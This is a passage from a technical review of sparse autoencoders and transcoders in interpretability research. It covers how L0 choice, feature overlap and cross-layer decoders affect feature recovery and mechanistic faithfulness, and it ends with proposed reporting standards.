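The true dictionary needs two latents for the second kind of input, so it always loses one of the features. The other dictionary has a latent for the combination but none for $f_2$ alone. It makes no error, so its variance explained is 100%, while the true dictionary's is −100%, which is worse than guessing the average.

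Allowing two latents to fire doesn't fully solve the problem here. Both dictionaries then have an MSE of zero, but the true one has an L0 of 1.5 and the wrong one an L0 of 1, so the wrong one still looks better on a plot of sparsity against error. This happens because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Researchers call this feature absorption, where an SAE gains sparsity by merging a specific feature with a more general one.

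Mixing features in one latent can lower the MSE even when the features are independent. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ each occur independently in half of the inputs and only one latent can be active per input, the true dictionary has an MSE of 0.25. Tilting the first latent about 32 degrees toward $f_2$ lowers the MSE to about 0.10.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two general results of this kind. The first concerns an SAE that can use only one latent at a time to represent two perpendicular features. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary with the lowest average error mixes them.

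The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use latents, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, which means that a small change to it will lower the error. The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly toward a feature $j$ that the SAE sometimes has to leave out:

$$d_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

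The squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$ on inputs where feature $j$ is present but left out, and rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ on the other inputs where latent $i$ fires. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the decrease is larger than the increase, so training that starts at the true dictionary will move away from it.

Both theorems assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and that the SAE has no offsets. They also don't explain all of the experimental results. In the proof, latents always tilt toward the missing feature, but in experiments they tilt away from features they rarely occur with and don't tilt at all when features are independent.

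The offset probably accounts for the difference. The experiments used BatchTopK, which in effect drops the weakest activations in a batch. If features are independent, the dropped activations are unrelated to which other latents fire, so a constant offset can compensate for the average amount lost. If features are correlated, the amount lost depends on which latents fire, and tilting those latents' directions reduces the error further.

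### What happens when L0 is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component.

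Negative components are especially worrying in language models because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative "Harry Potter" component. Steering a model with that latent would also needlessly push it away from Harry Potter.

The larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature was present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features were randomly correlated, and the true L0 was 11. SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

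They compared this second SAE with one they built by hand from the true directions, also limited to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 inputs, the trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73 and the hand-built one had 4.88. The hand-built SAE has to drop about six features per input and loses all of their strength, while the trained SAE's mixed latents recover some of it through the correlations.

The trained SAE reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary at every plotted L0 below 11, including an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the true features. Researchers who compare training methods by plotting reconstruction against L0 would therefore reject a method that always found the true dictionary at any L0 below the true value.

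An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. If the SAE may use more latents than there are features present, it can reconstruct a feature exactly by adding several latents that each point at an angle to it, as with the pairs of latents that cancel around a dominant direction. The SAE can then reach low error without any latent pointing along the feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct.

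Setting L0 too low also does more lasting damage than setting it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong at the end of training.

### Choosing L0 by the similarity between latents

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the dictionary alone, using the average cosine similarity between its latents, with signs ignored:

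$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. The reasoning is that mixing makes latents more alike. If two latents for perpendicular features both contain the same third feature with a weight of 0.3, their cosine rises from 0 to $0.3^2$, or 0.09. A researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the one at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest.

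In the 50-feature experiment, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. An SAE with only 25 latents had its minimum near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, its latents were partly mixed because it had too few of them.

They then tried the test on Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. In layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, which included its minimum. The curve bent upward as L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that value also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. In layer 12, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

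This is reasonable evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse, but it isn't a measurement of Gemma's true L0. Two indirect measures agree, and neither involves known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. There may not be a single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some of the layer 12 latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

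The measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ is also useless for comparing trained dictionaries with random ones. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.017, so an SAE with a frozen random decoder would get an excellent score without learning any features.

### When the correct L0 is not enough

Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAEs failed even with the correct L0. Their data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features were independent of one another, and an average of 20 were present on each input. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its dictionary size and sparsity matched the data.

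They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first with a small group of its latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. This favors putting common, general features in the first group.

In one experiment, every feature was present on 0.625% of inputs. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

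A score of 67% is less impressive than it sounds, because the earlier estimate for random dictionaries implies that choosing 20 latents one at a time from 3,200 random directions would explain around 90% of the variance in 100 dimensions. An SAE with a single-pass encoder can't select latents that well, but the estimate shows that many wrong dictionaries could score well on these data.

In the other experiment, the features had long-tailed rates, as real latents do, with the most common present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9%.

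The recovered features were nearly all common ones. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The rarer half accounts for less than 1%, so learning those features would hardly improve the reconstruction. Missing them may not matter much to someone who wants a general description of typical inputs, but it matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

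TopK strictly limits the number of active features on every input, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU limit only the average. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### A larger artificial benchmark

Fifty perpendicular features are far simpler than the features in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are present at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and there are weak random correlations between features. Most features also belong to trees in which a feature can occur only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent never occur together.

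Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Its results page gives these figures for an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features are present on average. F1 here measures how well each latent detects its closest feature.

| SAE design | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
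|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 83.5% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 79.5% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 79.2% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 77.9% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, like the step-by-step method described earlier for random dictionaries. They had the best reconstruction but the worst F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both F1 and MCC, despite ranking fourth for reconstruction. The ReLU design came last in both reconstruction and MCC, so a poor reconstruction score isn't a sign of good latents.

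To find out why matching pursuit scores so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions but kept the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. Apparently its more flexible selection uses accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error without finding the features.

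The features are easy to read from the activations. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The SAEs therefore fail because they have to find the features without labels, not because the activations lack the information.

Even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on the goal. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raised BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82 but left its MCC almost unchanged. Decode Research attributes this to feature absorption.

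Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on this dataset and got quite different results. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The designs ranked in the same order on variance explained, from 90% down to 77%, so in this case it was a good guide to which design recovered the true features best.

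Their 0.32 for BatchTopK isn't comparable with the MCC of 0.76 in the table, because the two scores average over different matches and the training set-ups differed. More surprisingly, Matryoshka came last in one study and first in the other. This may be partly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs a special loss term to revive latents that had stopped firing. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, recovery also improved for every design when L0 rose from 20 to 100, about three times the true value. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that setting L0 above its true value makes a dictionary worse.

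### Why the two studies disagree about L0

With the correct L0, BatchTopK recovered every feature in one study and almost none in the other. Correlations can't explain the difference, since only the data in the successful case had them. Rare features can't fully explain it either, because BatchTopK failed even when all features were equally common.

The most likely cause is overlap between features. An encoder detects a feature roughly by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. If $k$ features of strength 1 are present in $n$ dimensions with random directions, the other features add noise to this measurement with a typical size of about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

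| Artificial data | Features | Dimensions | Features present | Noise relative to a feature's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-feature experiment | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 (perpendicular) |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |

At a noise level of 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical present one, so choosing the right 20 in a single pass is very difficult. At 0.21, an absent feature would almost never look that strong.

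However, overlap doesn't make recovery impossible, since TopK found nearly all the features in the same data. Overlap seems to create many wrong dictionaries with low error, and which dictionary an SAE learns then depends on its design and training. Nobody has yet changed one study's data step by step to match the other's, so the relative importance of overlap, rarity and dictionary size is still unclear.

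### How far artificial data speak for real networks

All these datasets assume that features are directions that add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. If an SAE design can't recover features when this assumption is true, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where the assumption may be false. For example, other researchers have found that language models represent some concepts as circles, which no single direction can describe.

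This reasoning works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That is plausible for correlations between features but not for overlap between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion random features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By the same kind of calculation, matching the overlap in Korznikov and colleagues' data would take more than $10^{50}$ features.

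The noise from active features is a fairer comparison. If about 200 features are active at a time in Gemma-2-2B, as the decoder test suggests, the formula above gives a noise level of 0.29, which falls between those of the two larger datasets. A failure rate of over 90% is therefore not a good estimate for real SAEs, but it still proves that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while missing most features.

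SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models. As in language models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing tasks despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing. This makes the benchmark more credible for comparing designs, but the researchers had to guess the number of features, their correlations and their hierarchy. Known features also help check other evaluation methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found one benchmark score that ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

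TopK's success is a warning against choosing a design from artificial data alone. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with frozen random parts remained competitive with fully trained ones, as did SAEs of the other designs. They conclude that TopK's lead came from the simplified data. Their test can't establish this, because scores that barely separate trained SAEs from random baselines could also miss a real advantage. But Gerasimov and colleagues' retraining experiments on GPT-2 give it some support, since TopK had more latents that failed to reappear between runs than JumpReLU did at a similar L0.

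## When the output matches but the mechanism differs

Researchers can build small networks whose every step is known. A transcoder trained on such a network sometimes reproduces its output perfectly but computes it differently. Reconstruction error and splice cost can't detect the difference, because both depend only on outputs.

### Describing a vector and describing a computation

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that it is fairly safe to accept an SAE's description of what a vector contains. If the latents are readable and add up to the activation, they are a valid description of it, even if another description would be more convenient.

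*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through MLPs, which is possible because a transcoder's latents stand in for the MLP's neurons. But many procedures can compute the same function, so a transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. For example, two sorting algorithms can return the same list after different sequences of comparisons, so a description of how one sorts would be wrong for the other.

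A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the same output as the original network by the same intermediate steps. Splicing the reconstruction into the network tests only how much the network's predictions change on the test text. End-to-end SAEs, for example, can preserve those predictions while distorting the internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that matching outputs is a behavioural test, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike on every test input.

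Olah notes that each transcoder replaces a single layer and has to predict that layer's actual output. This is like requiring a sorting program to match another program's memory after every step. The requirement rules out many alternative mechanisms, but not all.

### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

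$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the neurons in the formula.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

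which fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has no such unit and treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer never did.

Memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty. The faithful solution needs three active latents on $p$, one for each 1, while the memorising solution needs only one. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising latent's strength on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the output is exactly right. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, using two fewer latents on it lowers average L0 by 0.1. The benefit grows with both the frequency of $p$ and the weight of the penalty. Olah found that the product of the two determined whether such latents formed. The three ordinary latents also changed direction slightly so that they no longer fired on $p$.

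The error shows up near $p$. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$ in the first three places. The memorising latent's strength falls to 0.9, so on its own it outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The difference would barely affect the reconstruction score on a test set that contains $p$ but few inputs close to it.

### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

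$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices, which is 6 in this example. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a large model, but it is enough to compare their effects on a random vector $v$:

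$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

The average of this over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty. With the penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, but the ordinary latents involved in $p$ stayed slightly off their correct directions.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary and sees two problems with the remedy. One is that a transcoder can get around it by learning latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. For example, a latent with strength $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a slope of 100 at $x = 1$ but a strength of only 0.01, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to an L1 penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the incentive to learn such latents.

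The other problem is superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong effect for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. The weak effects are by-products, so a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would model interference as well as the mechanism.

Even so, the Jacobian provides a test for existing transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder, treating each matrix as one long vector. The similarity was only about 0.3 for a transcoder on a later layer of Gemma 3 4B.

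Nearly all of that agreement came from latents that closely copied a single MLP neuron in both input and output. These latents alone matched the full transcoder's score, while the others together scored about 0.05. The others were also much less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and passing their output through a trained linear map. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but left a much higher fraction of variance unexplained. So part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

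The low Jacobian score is harder to interpret. It measures only the effects of very small changes, and by Olah's argument, superposition would keep even a good transcoder's score below 1. But interference alone is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.05.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Circuits built from ordinary (per-layer) transcoders can be long and repetitive, because a model often carries the same information through many layers and amplifies it along the way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. Per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

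Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads from one layer but has a separate output direction, or decoder, for that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is the sum of what all latents up to that layer write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the whole chain with latents in the first layer.

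The CLT's version of the circuit is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out part of the mechanism. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The CLT's version doesn't show this interaction, so it is incomplete if the model really works that way.

### Two steps that become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) tests this risk on a network with hand-set weights. It has two layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

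$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. So the network has to compute the XORs before it can combine them.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four cancelled the outputs that should be absent when one of the XORs is false.

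A simplified latent of the first type shows the shortcut. Its strength, $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, is 1 for the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 for the other 15 inputs. The latent can write $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ directly to the second layer's output. The original network calculates $i$ from $e$ and $g$, but this latent supplies all three values at once, like an entry in a lookup table.

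Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed its output perfectly. Their second layer read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the answer was true, as in the original network. The two decompositions have the same MSE and variance explained, but only the per-layer version recovers the second step.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty often fails to discourage a CLT from learning a shallow lookup table instead of a step-by-step circuit, even though the lookup table usually needs more latents. Lange and colleagues explain that once a latent is active, it can write to further layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

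The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues charges an active latent

$$\lambda \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a\big)$$

where $a$ is the latent's strength, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is all of its decoders joined into one long vector. By Pythagoras, four decoders of length 1 at four different layers have a joint length of 2, not 4. The tanh function also levels off at 1. With $c\,a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a latent with one decoder costs $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76, and a latent with four costs $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96. Four separate latents with one decoder each would cost 3.05.

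A TopK rule makes extra decoders completely free, since it limits only the number of active latents.

Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the decoders' lengths, so that four decoders of length 1 would count as 4, but had not yet tested this. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. This may be partly because tanh levels off, so when a latent's penalty is already near the maximum, another decoder barely increases it.

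### Indirect evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in real models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers.

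They then traced several dozen prompts through Gemma-2-2B, using public per-layer transcoders and a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT). With the per-layer transcoders, contributions to the top prediction built up steadily from layer to layer. With the CLT, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers.

Not all CLTs show this concentration in the first layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base that could distribute a fixed total of 360 active latents over 36 layers. The largest share went to layer 16, in the part of the model that was hardest to reconstruct. But early layers got more latents than their low error would suggest. The last layer got fewer than one on average, because latents from earlier layers were already reconstructing much of its output. This fits the idea that early latents help reconstruct the outputs of later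 layers, though the effect is weaker than in GPT-2.

The most detailed case concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. The licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. Per-layer transcoders suggest that two groups of latents combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

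The verb latents don't seem specific to the licence. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT, whose "sell" latents connected mainly to latents in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or fire all the time. A researcher with only the CLT would conclude that the model had memorised the passage.

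Lange and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma-2-2B. The CLT could be right about this passage, and the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The model responds as expected to steering on the verb latents, which makes them more credible but doesn't establish how the model normally produces the word.

Addition is a similar case. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Transcoder circuits for the same task instead contain latents for particular combinations of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another in 9. The transcoders may match the model's answer on each prompt while breaking up a geometric structure that all the prompts share.

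### Does an unfaithful circuit matter if its answers are right?

Some readers of the work by Lange and colleagues objected that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One suggested trying the XOR network on values other than 1 and −1. A table made of the simplified latents above gives wrong predictions on some of these values. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the original network computes $e = 2$ and then $i = 1$, but none of the four latents for true answers fires, so the table gives $i = 0$.

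Lange and colleagues agreed that this would be a useful test, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Comparing their outputs could not distinguish them, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. The objector was unpersuaded and cared about faithfulness only as far as it affects predictions.

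The disagreement narrows if predictions include what happens when someone alters the network. If the second-layer neuron in the XOR network is deleted, the network can no longer write $i$. Cutting the connection between the layers also breaks the calculation. The CLT's circuit predicts that neither the neuron nor the connection is needed. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing an intermediate step needs correct predictions about the edit, even if the CLT matches the unedited network's output on every input.

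Another reader thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so they don't expect this to be an isolated mistake. The calculation of decoder penalties supports their claim about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often real CLTs take the shortcut. The researchers were still working on more cases.

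### Error nodes

Errors build up when a CLT's predictions replace every MLP in a model at once, as they did with several SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model. Its average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the fully replaced model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original found too easy.)

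To trace a circuit, some researchers add the reconstruction errors back in, as others do with SAEs. They build this corrected model separately for each prompt, with a fixed error vector for each layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model matches the original only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

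The result is an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens to the active latents and the latents to the output. Each link's weight is the direct effect of one node on the next. The added errors appear as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When the prompt was a disguised request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not identify what triggered the model's refusal.

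### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both ignore the signs of the links and scale each node's incoming links to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged across nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

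Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from latent A, 30% from latent B and 20% from an error node. A gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from errors, and B gets half from each. Then

$$\text{replacement} = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = 0.75$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the step from A to the output even when A's own input is partly unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, but completeness only from 0.78 to 0.80.

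These scores are related to reconstruction error but can rank decompositions differently. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on the same 100 prompts:

| CLT design | L0, all layers | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across all layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
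| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The JumpReLU design had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths through the graph. A lower KL divergence doesn't guarantee a better replacement score either. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

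*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose as conversations got longer. The reason is still unclear, so it is safest to compare scores on the same prompts.

Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness. The CLT for the XOR network leaves no reconstruction error, so its error nodes contribute nothing and both scores are 1, even though its circuit leaves out the second step.

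### Testing a traced mechanism

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so testing it requires changing something in that model. Ameisen and colleagues weaken, remove or reverse a latent's contribution over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs within that range fixed, and let the change propagate through the later layers. They then compare the effects on other latents and on the output with the graph's predictions.

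Some of these predictions are almost certain to succeed. If the graph shows latent A directly activating latent B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the link is just the overlap between what A writes and what B reads. If B is supposed to activate C, and C to promote a word, the real test is whether suppressing A also weakens C and the word.

Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for $36 + 59$ only partly confirm the proposed mechanism. In this circuit, one path handles the last digits and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit fits the idea that the model was now adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The results support the separation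 into two paths more than they support any exact account of the last-digit path.

For each of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graph, one at a time. The graph's values for the influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the corrected model and the original, then compared how activations changed in each. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the disagreement grew considerably over further layers. The traced mechanisms are therefore more reliable over a few layers than over a long chain. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores, so avoiding cross-layer decoders doesn't remove the problem.

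The successful tests also call for caution because the researchers often changed whole groups of latents at once, chose the layer range with the largest effect, and needed changes much stronger than simply removing latents. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests don't cover how the model determines which earlier tokens to use.

To check for a skipped step, Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between two layers for the relevant feature. The behaviour should persist if the layers only reinforce the same feature. It should fail if the later layer transforms something the earlier one computed, in which case a faithful circuit needs a latent for the intermediate result. This test is easy in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to find the directions that carry the intermediate result. Per-layer transcoders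 can suggest candidates, as they did for the verbs in the licence, but those candidates need the same test.

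## What a report should state

A reader who sees only "99% of variance explained" can't tell which formula produced the figure, which tokens it covers, or whether random directions would have scored nearly as well. A complete report needs about seven items. Some come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from the experiments in earlier sections.

### Seven items and their origins

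- The exact formula, the test tokens, and any normalisation or exclusions. This is an inference from how much these choices can change the score of a single SAE.
- Variance explained with and without dominant directions such as PC1. Delisle and Tan give both figures in their own results but don't propose a reporting rule, so this is also an inference.
- L0 and the spread of firing rates. Karvonen and colleagues ask for results at several L0 values. The firing rates are an inference, since a low average can hide latents that are almost always on.
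- The splice cost in nats and the KL divergence, with the zero point of any percentage. Gurnee asked for the KL divergence beside a noise baseline. The raw units and the zero point are inferences.
- Scores for trivial solutions and frozen baselines under the same budget, meaning equal numbers of latents, active latents and training tokens. Korznikov and colleagues ask for the frozen baselines, and the trivial solutions are an inference.
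- Results from several training seeds, which Korznikov and colleagues request "where feasible".
- The claim that each number supports. This is an inference, although the protocol described next comes close to it.

### Two published protocols

Korznikov and colleagues end their paper with a protocol for anyone who offers good scores as evidence that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

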